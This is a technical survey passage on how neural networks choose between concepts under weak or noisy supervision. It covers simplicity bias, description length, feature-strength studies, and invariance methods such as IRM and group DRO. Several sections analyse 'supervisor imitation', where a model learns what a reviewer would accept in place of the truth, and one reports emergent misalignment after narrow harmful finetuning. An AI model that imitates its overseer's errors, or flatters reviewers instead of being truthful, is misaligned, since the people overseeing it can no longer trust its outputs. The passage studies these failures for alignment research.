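Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether the digit is 5 or more. Each image comes from one of two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. In some versions, images also have a watermark along the right edge, a pattern chosen at random from a bank used only for that image's environment.

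The first experiment has no watermarks, and three quarters of its images come from the same environment. A rule based on colour is right 75% of the time, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while the digit's shape predicts every label. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

The second experiment is more relevant to weak supervision. The two environments are equally common, so colour alone does not predict the label. The experimenters flip 15% of the labels at random, and the colour follows the flipped label rather than the true digit. A network that classifies every digit correctly by shape matches only 85% of the labels. A network that memorizes which of 100 watermarks belong to which environment can do better, because the environment and the colour together determine the label, even when the label is wrong.

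As the number of images grew, networks first relied on the digit's shape, then switched to the watermark. Marty and colleagues present this as a complex environmental cue displacing a robust feature. It is also a good model of supervisor imitation, because the complicated rule replaces the simpler one by reproducing labelling mistakes. The preference for simplicity had favoured a spurious feature in the first experiment, but in the second it favoured the intended concept until there was enough data to overcome it.

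The team then varied the noise and the number of watermarks. The dataset size at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. Larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch, as predicted. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature completely for another.

This agreement is impressive, but it comes from a very limited setting. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and started from random weights, and the theory considers only rules that use separate features. The predictions also required the experimenters to know every candidate feature in advance. They estimated each description length by training networks on data in which all the other features had been shuffled. To do the same for "this answer is true", a trainer would need a set of answers with correct labels, which weak supervision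 lacks.

### When more weak labels make the model worse

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the theory would mean for the reviewer who marks answers. The proxy is a crude rule such as "the answer cites a source", the intended concept is "the answer is true", and supervisor imitation is "this reviewer would accept the answer".

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per label | Total cost, 1,000 labels | Total cost, 20,000 labels | Total cost, 100,000 labels |
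|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 200 | 0.30 | **500** | 6,200 | 30,200 |
| Intended concept | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | **3,000** | 7,000 |
| Supervisor imitation | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

The model switches from the proxy to the intended concept at $(2{,}000-200)/(0.30-0.05) = 7{,}200$ labels, and from the intended concept to imitation at $(5{,}000-2{,}000)/0.05 = 60{,}000$ labels. Beyond 60,000, more labels from the same reviewer make the model worse.

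Pretraining changes the costs, because a model that already represents a concept needs fewer examples to learn it. Marty and colleagues suggest this as a reason why pretraining helps, since it could make the robust rule cheap enough to win on a small dataset. But it could make imitation cheaper too:

| Cost of intended concept | Cost of imitation | Range in which the intended concept wins |
|---|---|---|
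| 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 7,200 to 60,000 labels |
| 500 bits | 5,000 bits | 1,200 to 90,000 labels |
| 500 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,200 to 10,000 labels |
| 500 bits | 560 bits or less | none |

In the last row, imitation becomes the best rule before the intended concept overtakes the proxy, so no amount of weakly labelled data gives the right result. This might happen with a model that has a detailed understanding of human reviewers.

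A trainer can't find the upper end of the range by testing on held-out answers marked by the same reviewer, because agreement with those marks improves when the model switches from predicting the truth to imitating the reviewer. The trainer can detect the switch only with correct labels for answers the reviewer misjudges.

Burns and colleagues saw something similar when their students' accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell during a single pass through the weak labels. This is suggestive, but the theory compares networks trained to convergence on datasets of different sizes, not different points in one training run.

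### Simple for which model?

The theory that networks learn simple concepts predicts nothing if the only evidence that a concept is simple is that a network learned it. Researchers have to measure simplicity before they know which concept the network learns, and they have to measure it on the same model, because simplicity depends on the model as well as the data.

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested this by comparing how accurately different models distinguished pairs of image categories, such as flowers and aquatic mammals. The models' difficulty rankings were positively correlated, but some only weakly. Bell and Sagun then tried to predict difficulty from the images alone, using the distance between the two categories' average images. This distance explained almost none of the variation ($R^2 = 0.058$), and for many pairs a greater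 distance went with lower accuracy. A different measure of the images might predict difficulty better.

For language models, the natural approach is to apply prequential coding to finetuning, starting from the pretrained weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define such a quantity. They add up the losses on each training label before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost the finished model:

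$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ is the finished model. The difference estimates how much generalizable information the model learned from the labels. Random labels give a value near zero, because they contain nothing that generalizes. Donoway and colleagues want to use the measure to distinguish finetuning that brings out an ability the model already has from finetuning that teaches it a new one.

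This would be a reasonable way to compare the concepts in the worked example. The trainer would finetune one copy of the model on truth labels and another on the reviewer's marks, and see which concept the model learned more easily. The reviewer's marks are plentiful, but the truth labels would have to come from questions that experts can answer, and truth might be easier or harder to learn on those than on the questions the trainer cares about.

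### Forecasting what a language model will learn

Experts' intuition about which rule a model will learn is a poor substitute for measurement. Finetuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice in one field, can make it give stereotypically evil answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) reports that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey. A narrow rule ("give harmful answers on this subject") and a general one ("give harmful answers") both fit the training data. The general rule was measurably more stable and more efficient, which is a good explanation of the result, but one found only after the result was known.

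Researchers have used pretrained representations to try to predict which concept a model will learn. According to *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), experiments by Lovering and colleagues suggest that how much finetuning data a model needs before it uses the relevant feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with the spurious one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and uses probes to estimate the features' description lengths in GPT-2. In its sentiment tasks, the spurious feature's description length ranged from about a fifth to more than five times that of the target feature.

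*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) points out that language models sometimes adopt superficial rules during finetuning even though they are known to represent grammatical features. The paper pretrains versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, then finetunes them on ambiguous tasks that either a grammatical or a superficial rule would solve.

The most direct recent test is *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The post finetuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two ways. For example, one category might contain code with Spanish text and the other English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code then showed which difference the model had learned, in this case the language.

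The study covers 37 features and 1,326 such contests. The author gave each feature a single strength, like a chess rating, and predicted that the model would follow the stronger feature in each contest. With strengths fitted to all the other pairs, these predictions were correct for 92.4% of the held-out pairs. The ranking was also consistent. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4% of the time.

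Writing style and language were strong features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. In one experiment, the model had to separate emotional, false passages from unemotional, accurate ones. When it was then given a passage that was neutral in tone but false in every sentence, it sorted the passage by tone and grouped it with the accurate ones. The model learned the proxy even though the labels matched the truth perfectly. In a 27-billion-parameter model, lying was a somewhat stronger feature and harmfulness a much stronger one.

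This only partly counts as predicting generalization before training, because the strengths come from finetuning the same model on other pairs. But they also correlate with a measurement on the original model, which is how far each feature shifts the model's internal activations just before it answers. The rank correlation was 0.85. It fell to 0.63 when the measurement was averaged over the whole passage, so a trainer would need to know where to measure.

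A single number per feature doesn't capture everything that affects which concept the model learns. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When features were nearly equal in strength, training often produced a model that gave the same answer every time. AI agents ran most of the experiments without a detailed code review, so the author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion in the post is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%.

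The post also tests ways of changing which feature the model learns. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved finetuning towards it. Adding examples in which the weaker feature contradicted the stronger one also worked, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The description-length theory roughly predicts this, because each exception adds a certain number of bits to the stronger rule's description length, however many other examples there are.

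In another test, the author added a whole group of correctly labeled passages showing one kind of disagreement between the two features. The model then sorted the opposite kind correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically once the gap in strength passed about 12.7 nats, a logarithmic unit (12.7 nats equals odds of more than 300,000 to 1). Most failures involved lying and similar features.

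In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) take a cleaner measurement before training, although they don't test two competing concepts. They gave arbitrary new labels to facts a model already knew. If every European place is labeled "crab" and every Asian place "zebra", a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich. All the models learned their training examples perfectly, so the question was whether they had merely memorized them.

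Before finetuning, Mehri and Schütze tested how well a linear probe could read the original fact (here, the continent) from the model's activations. Across 70 kinds of fact, the probe's accuracy correlated with later generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. It remained a good predictor after they controlled for how well the model could recall the facts when asked. Probe accuracy is therefore a better guide to generalization than recall is.

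A probe doesn't always work this well. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The models learned about the positions of 5,175 cities from statements such as the distance between two cities. Yang and Park then finetuned the models to compute angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested them on angles that involved cities from both groups.

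All the models had nearly the same pretraining loss, and most did well on new examples similar to the training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on angles from the other side of the divide. A linear probe taken before finetuning ranked 7 of the 15 best models in its top tenth, where chance would put one or two, but it missed the other 8.

The representation still mattered. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to match a good one's internal activations, their accuracy after finetuning rose from the floor to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs made no difference. So something in the activations determined generalization, and the probe captured only part of it.

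These studies make it plausible that a trainer could predict from a model's activations how likely the model is to learn a given concept. None of them runs the experiment that a trainer who wants to use weak supervision would need, which is to measure both "true" and "this reviewer would accept it" in a model and then train the model on the reviewer's marks.

### Training several hypotheses and choosing one

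If a network learns the simplest rule by default, a trainer can make it search for others. Training several networks separately and combining them isn't enough. When Shah and colleagues tried this, every network in the ensemble relied on the same simple feature.

One option is to suppress the simple feature. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attach a small auxiliary network to an early layer of an image classifier and train it to predict the label from the features in that layer. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and train the layers below it until its predictions are uniform across the classes. This erases the features the auxiliary network was using, so the later layers have to rely on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, accuracy improved by about 11% relative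 to the baselines.

Tiwari and Shenoy warn that the simple feature may be the right one, so they use accuracy on validation data to choose how much to erase. With a weak supervisor, the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels. In the worked example, erasing the crude proxy helps a model trained on 5,000 labels. But a model trained on 20,000 labels has already learned the intended concept, and erasing that concept would leave it imitating the supervisor.

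The alternative is to keep several rules and choose between them later. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), train a set of models together and penalize them for being sensitive to the same parts of the input. Lee, Yao and Finn, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), give one network several output heads, each of which is a hypothesis about the labels. The heads all have to fit the training labels, but the method pushes their predictions apart on unlabelled data. With $h_i$ for the heads, the objective is

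$$\sum_i \text{loss}(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(h_i; h_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(h_i).$$

$I(h_i;h_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when one head's answers give no information about the other's. $R$ keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, so that no head can minimize the second term by always answering "yes". The trainer then gets correct labels for a few examples and keeps the head that matches them.

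This makes very efficient use of trusted labels. Suppose one head has learned truth and another has learned what the reviewer would accept, and they disagree on 10 of 100 answers, as in the reviewer example. If an expert checks answers at random, it takes 29 checks to have a 95% chance of including one on which the heads disagree. If the trainer sends the expert an answer on which they disagree, one check settles it. (Retraining only the network's last layer is another way to use a small trusted set, but it needs more than one or two labels.)

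The hard part is getting one of the heads to learn truth. On those same hundred answers, truth and acceptance agree so often that they share about 0.53 bits of mutual information, out of a maximum of about 1. The objective penalizes that pair and would score two rules with less mutual information better, even if neither of them is truth. The trainer needs unlabelled answers on which truth and acceptance differ much more often. If the four kinds of answer (true or false, convincing or not) were equally common, the mutual information would be zero.

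The reviewer's mistakes cause a worse problem, because every head has to fit the training labels, including the wrong ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a head that learned truth would have a higher training loss than one that learned acceptance, so training would push it towards acceptance. A trainer could let each head disagree with 10% of the labels, but then many other rules would also qualify. The method suits a trainer who can first collect answers that the reviewer labels correctly, such as those to easy questions, and who has harder questions available as unlabelled data.

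The trainer also can't replace trusted labels with an unsupervised score when choosing between candidate models. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted an image classifier to blurred photographs by making its predictions more confident, without using labels. Five runs with different random seeds ended with almost identical confidence scores, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the best score had the second-worst accuracy.

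Shamsi and colleagues respond by making several adapted versions of the model differ from one another and averaging their predictions, which improved accuracy by a few percentage points in their tests. Averaging makes sense when the versions make different mistakes about the same thing. It doesn't help if one version predicts what is true and another predicts what a reviewer would accept, because their answers are opposite whenever the reviewer would be wrong.

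## How does an invariance objective choose between concepts?

Statisticians used stability across environments as a test for causes before machine-learning researchers turned it into a training objective for neural networks.

### Searching for causes that hold everywhere

*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) starts from the idea that a model that uses all the direct causes of an outcome should predict it equally well when circumstances change, provided the change doesn't act on the outcome itself. A model that uses mere correlates may fail. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, finds the models that predict equally well in every environment, then looks for what they have in common.

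In the linear case, they assume that some set of inputs $S^*$ satisfies

$$Y^e = X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$. Here $Y^e$ is the outcome, $X^e$ the inputs, and $\gamma^*$ a list of weights that are zero for every input outside $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the inputs in $S^*$ and has the same distribution in every environment. The method then has three steps:

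1. For every possible set of inputs, test whether a regression on that set has the same weights and the same spread of errors in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail the test.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every remaining set.

Suppose someone wants to predict a river's level ($Y$) from rainfall ($X_1$) and the reading of a gauge ($X_2$), all measured as deviations from their averages. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge. The data come from two regions. Rainfall has variance 1 in region A and 9 in region B. In both regions, the river's level equals the rainfall plus noise of variance 1, and the gauge reading equals the level plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions come out as follows:

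| Inputs used | Weights in region A | Weights in region B | Error variance in A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 10 | Discarded |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Kept |
| Gauge | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 and 0.91 | Discarded |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Kept |

Rainfall is the only input in both of the remaining sets, so the method correctly reports it as a cause.

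The third step makes the method conservative. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the true set $S^*$ survives with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it survives, it contains every reported input, because the method reports only inputs that appear in all surviving sets. The method therefore rarely reports a false cause, though it may miss true ones. With only one environment, the empty set passes and the method reports nothing.

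Peters and colleagues also applied the method to experiments in which biologists had switched off individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in these experiments than in ordinary cells. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so YPL273W remained a plausible cause.

The search becomes impractical with many inputs, since 20 inputs already have over a million subsets. It also makes little sense for images, where no individual pixel determines whether the image shows a cow.

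### From a test to a training objective

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over sets of inputs with training. They also relaxed the requirement that the noise be the same everywhere, because some environments are simply harder to predict than others. Their main example, in the notation that Lopez-Paz uses for it, is

$$X_1 \sim N(0, e^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, e^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1),$$

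where $N(0, v)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. This is the river again, except that the river's own noise now changes along with the rainfall. A regression on both inputs gives them weights of $1/(e^2+1)$ and $e^2/(e^2+1)$. These are (0.5, 0.5) in an environment with $e^2=1$ and (0.1, 0.9) in one with $e^2=9$. When the river is harder to predict from rainfall, the gauge deserves more trust. A regression on rainfall alone always gives a weight of 1.

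Invariant causal prediction would reject rainfall here, because the regression's errors have variance 1 in one environment and 9 in the other. It would reject the other three sets too. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted an objective that still selects rainfall, because rainfall's weight is the same in both environments.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

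$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The first part favors low error. The constraint requires that choosing $w$ using the features and data from only one environment give the same $w$, whichever environment is used. This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimization for each environment.

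For the usual classification loss and an unrestricted classifier, Lopez-Paz writes the constraint as

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X).$$

The label $Y$ is independent of the environment $E$ given the features. Once a model has an example's features, knowing which environment the example came from doesn't help it predict the label.

The colour of the ground fails this condition in the photographs from two countries, where 80% and 90% of the cows stand on grass. If cows and camels are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, a photograph with green ground shows a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, so a model that uses only colour violates the constraint. Animal shape satisfies it if animals with a given shape are cows equally often in both countries.

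The weights (0.5, 0.5) were optimal in both regions A and B, where only the rainfall changed. IRM takes the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint, so it would keep the gauge, which lowers the error from 1 to 0.5. Invariant causal prediction left the gauge out because rainfall alone also passed the test.

### The penalty used in practice

The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network. Penalizing the differences between the best classifiers for each environment would be simpler, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this fails in the regression example. If the representation shrinks $X_2$ almost to zero, the best classifier has an enormous weight that offsets the shrinking. The penalty therefore jumps at the point where the representation drops $X_2$ altogether, and gradient-based training cannot reach that point.

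They solve this by fixing the classifier. Any change to $w$ can be absorbed into $\Phi$, so they set $w$ to the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. The practical objective, called IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the ordinary loss in environment $e$. In $w \cdot \Phi$, $w$ multiplies all the model's outputs, and the gradient $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ measures how quickly the loss would change if $w$ moved away from 1. The gradient is zero when scaling the outputs up or down could not reduce the loss in that environment. $\lambda$ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy.

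Scaling a classifier's outputs changes how confident its predictions are. A model that relies on colour would need to be 80% confident in one country and 90% in the other, so no single level of confidence is right for both, and the penalty detects that mismatch.

In the regression example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) have no penalty at $e^2=1$, where they are optimal. At $e^2=9$, the model could reduce its error by making all its predictions about 17% larger. The gradient there is $-4$, so the penalty is 16. Only two linear rules have zero penalty in both environments, one that uses $X_1$ as its prediction and one that always predicts zero. Of these, the first has the lower ordinary loss, with squared errors of 1 and 9 compared with 2 and 18 for predicting zero.

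A small penalty is generally weaker evidence of invariance than it is here. For example, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that has a tiny penalty but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on data sufficiently different from the training data.

### When does the invariant rule pay?

At $e^2=1$, the rule with weights (0.5, 0.5) has an expected squared error of

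$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times v,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the noise in $X_2$. The invariant rule ignores $X_2$, so its error is 1 whatever happens to the gauge.

If the gauge breaks and $v$ rises to 100, the first rule's error is 25.25. If the gauge keeps working as it did in training ($v=1$), the error is 0.5, half that of the invariant rule. The two rules have the same error at $v=3$. Invariance therefore protects against a feature that stops working, but loses accuracy if the feature would have continued to work. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the model's later data will differ from its training data.

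Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding in the common case where people label inputs by looking at them and follow nearly the same procedure in every environment. The relation between the whole input and the label is then often already stable. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from somewhere else, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. The reviewer's marks on a hundred answers are labels of the first kind, since the reviewer reads each answer before marking it.

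### Objectives that hold something else constant

Two related objectives compare environments by their losses. Risk extrapolation, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduces, tries to make the average loss equal in every environment. Its simpler version adds the variance of the losses as a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e R^e(\theta) + \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).$$

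The reasoning is that a model that uses colour will do better in environments where colour is a better clue, so its losses will differ between environments. Training may even increase the loss in the easier environment to make the losses equal. The method can also help when only the mix of inputs changes, where IRM is not expected to improve on ordinary training. But it cannot distinguish a model that has learned too little from an environment with noisier labels.

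Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) doesn't require anything to be equal. It minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R^g(\theta).$$

The table applies all four objectives to the regression example to show how much the choice of objective matters. It assumes unlimited data, split equally between $e^2=1$ and $e^2=9$, and a very large $\lambda$ for the two penalties. The last column gives the error at $e^2=1$ after the gauge breaks.

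| Objective | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Error at $e^2=1$ | Error at $e^2=9$ | Error with broken gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.17 and 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 81.0 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| IRM | 1 and 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Risk extrapolation selects the gauge alone, which is the worst choice if the gauge breaks. The gauge's noise is the same in both environments, so copying its reading gives equal errors, whereas rainfall, the true cause, predicts the river better in one environment than in the other. IRM's inventors designed this example, and it suits their method. If the noise in $Y$ had stayed the same and the gauge's noise had changed, requiring equal losses would have favoured rainfall.

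Group DRO does little better here than ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, its solutions also solve ordinary training with the environments reweighted. In this case all the weight goes to the environment with $e^2=9$, where the gauge is most useful.

Group DRO's reweighting still helps a lot when the groups separate examples that fit the proxy from those that contradict it. Sagawa and colleagues formed such groups by hand, for example "waterbirds on land". At first the method did nothing for their hair-colour task, because the network fitted every training image and no group had any loss to reduce. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training stopped early. A trainer can define these groups only after identifying the spurious feature and labelling it in the training data.

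### Coloured digits

The experiment that made IRM well known uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. They built it as follows:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Choose the colour to match the label, after any flip, in 80% of images in the first training environment and 90% in the second. In the test environment, the colour matches the label in only 10%.

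Because of the random label flips, a model that recognizes every digit perfectly agrees with 75% of the labels in every environment. A model that uses only colour agrees with 85% of the training labels on average and 10% of the test labels. Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so the usual practice of minimizing training error favours the wrong feature.

| Training method | Accuracy on training environments | Accuracy on test environment |
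|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images with the colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of the test accuracy of a model trained without colour information, although colour was not specified as the feature to ignore. It did this by giving up some training accuracy.

The flips are also a simple case of incorrect labels. IRM tolerated them because they were random and equally common in both training environments, so shape had the same relationship to the label in both. Systematic errors could affect IRM differently.

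IRM could hardly have a more favourable test than two hand-built environments that differ only in the strength of one clue. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) cites a broader comparison on image tasks, in which neither IRM nor other invariance objectives consistently beat ordinary training.

### Where do environments come from?

Sometimes different data sources, such as hospitals, countries or wildlife cameras, serve as the environments. Peters and colleagues point out that nobody needs to know what differs between the sources, as long as the differences don't change how the outcome responds to its causes. Merging two such sources is safe for their method but makes it harder to identify causes.

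Splitting one dataset is riskier. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a random split is useless because both halves have the same distribution, while a split on an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations and destroy the relation the trainer wants to find. In the causal setting, Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the data are split on any variable that the outcome does not influence, such as one measured earlier. The river data could therefore be split by season but not by gauge reading.

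Someone still has to decide which splits are relevant. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo as saying that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and regards this as a central obstacle to the approach. People may also overlook features that mislead a network, because people can't always see them.

Creager and colleagues therefore infer the environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model. They train a reference model with ERM, freeze it, and split the training examples into two environments to maximize the IRM penalty. This finds the split on which the reference model looks least invariant. Finally, they train a new model on those environments with IRM or group DRO.

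If the reference model uses only colour, the ideal split puts all the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first and is always wrong in the second, a much larger difference than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy to 68.4%, slightly above the 65.5% that IRM reached in the same study with the original environments. On the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO reached 84.6% using the true groups.

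The method depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the digit labels, shape became a better clue than colour and ERM learned shape. The inferred environments then separated images by whether shape matched the label, and the final model did badly. When they built the reference model to use only colour, the method worked at every noise level.

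Results can also depend on when the reference model stops training. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) shows that an earlier method reached 79% worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs with perfectly timed stopping, but 68% without it. Finding the right moment required validation data with human-labeled environments, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

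Their own method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), deliberately makes the reference models worse. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. If a network confidently disagrees with the label of an example it wasn't trained on, XRM often replaces the label with that network's prediction and trains the other network on the new label. With two classes, a prediction made with confidence $p$ replaces the label with probability $2p-1$, so 90% confidence gives an 80% chance. This reinforces the networks' reliance on a simple rule until they misclassify nearly all the exceptions to it. XRM then puts every example that either network misclassifies relative to its original label in one environment and the rest in the other.

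With these environments, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets, compared with 80.6% using human annotations. Pezeshki and colleagues also choose XRM's settings without annotations, by picking those that change the most labels.

However, XRM replaces human annotations with the assumption that the feature a network learns first is the wrong one. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of the coloured digits that look identical once the environments are pooled. In both, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. In one version, shape's relation to the label is stable and colour's relation reverses at test time. The roles are swapped in the other version.

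| Stable feature | ERM, test accuracy | XRM with group DRO, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | 85% | 57% |

No method could do well on both from the pooled data alone, because the data are the same and the right answers differ.

The assumption would be dangerous with the reviewer's marks. Suppose a model trained on the hundred answers has learned to recognize true ones. Its apparent mistakes would then be the ten answers that the reviewer marked wrongly, and inference would put those ten in a separate environment. Truth would match all the marks in one environment and none in the other, while "the reviewer would accept it" would match every mark in both. An invariance objective trained on these environments would therefore reject truth as a spurious feature.

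## When can invariance objectives be proved to succeed or fail?

An invariance objective can select a rule that depends on spurious features even when the environments are well chosen and the labels follow the intended concept. For data simple enough to analyse exactly, researchers have worked out when this happens. Several of their theorems assume unlimited data from each environment, so the failures they describe come from the objective, not from sampling noise.

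### How many environments are enough?

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski assume that each example starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The label then shifts the averages of two groups of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The features in $z_c$ are invariant because $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while those in $z_e$ are spurious because $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change. The model receives only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, which mixes the two groups without losing information. The best invariant predictor uses all of $z_c$ and none of $z_e$.

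When $f$ is linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of training environments $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, then apart from unlikely coincidences, every useful linear rule that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_e$, some rule that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a rule that uses them.

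The proof combines unstable features into a stable one. Suppose photographs of cows and camels have two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the blueness of the sky, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives invented averages for cows, and the averages for camels are the negatives of these.

| Environment | Ground | Sky | Ground + sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
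| Country B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With data from A and B only, the sum of ground and sky has a stable relation to the label, although neither feature does alone. The sum averages 3 for cows and $-3$ for camels in both countries, with the same variance, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both. That classifier satisfies the IRM constraint and is about 98% accurate without using the animal. Adding country C rules out this classifier, and no other weighting of ground and sky has the same nonzero average in all three countries. With 100 spurious features, the trainer would need 101 environments to rule out every such combination.

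A simulation matched the theorem. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while six spurious ones gave 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed just as badly when the experimenters reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor. Even then, training often ended at the ERM solution unless the experimenters tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

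Other methods need fewer environments because they use more information about the data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) assumes the same kind of data and identifies the invariant features directly from its statistics. The method needs $d_e + 1$ environments if it uses only each class's averages, but a constant number if it also uses variances and covariances. A later version, in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), needs about $d_e/k + 1$ environments when there are $k$ classes, so with $d_e = 100$, ten classes would reduce the number from 101 to 11. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) also proves that the number can grow more slowly than $d_e$, but describes its assumptions about the data as fairly special. A trainer who doesn't know how a reviewer's answers are distributed cannot count on these reductions.

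### A predictor that passes the test and still fails

Counting environments no longer helps when the features are mixed nonlinearly and the representation can be nonlinear too. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant on the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
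2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
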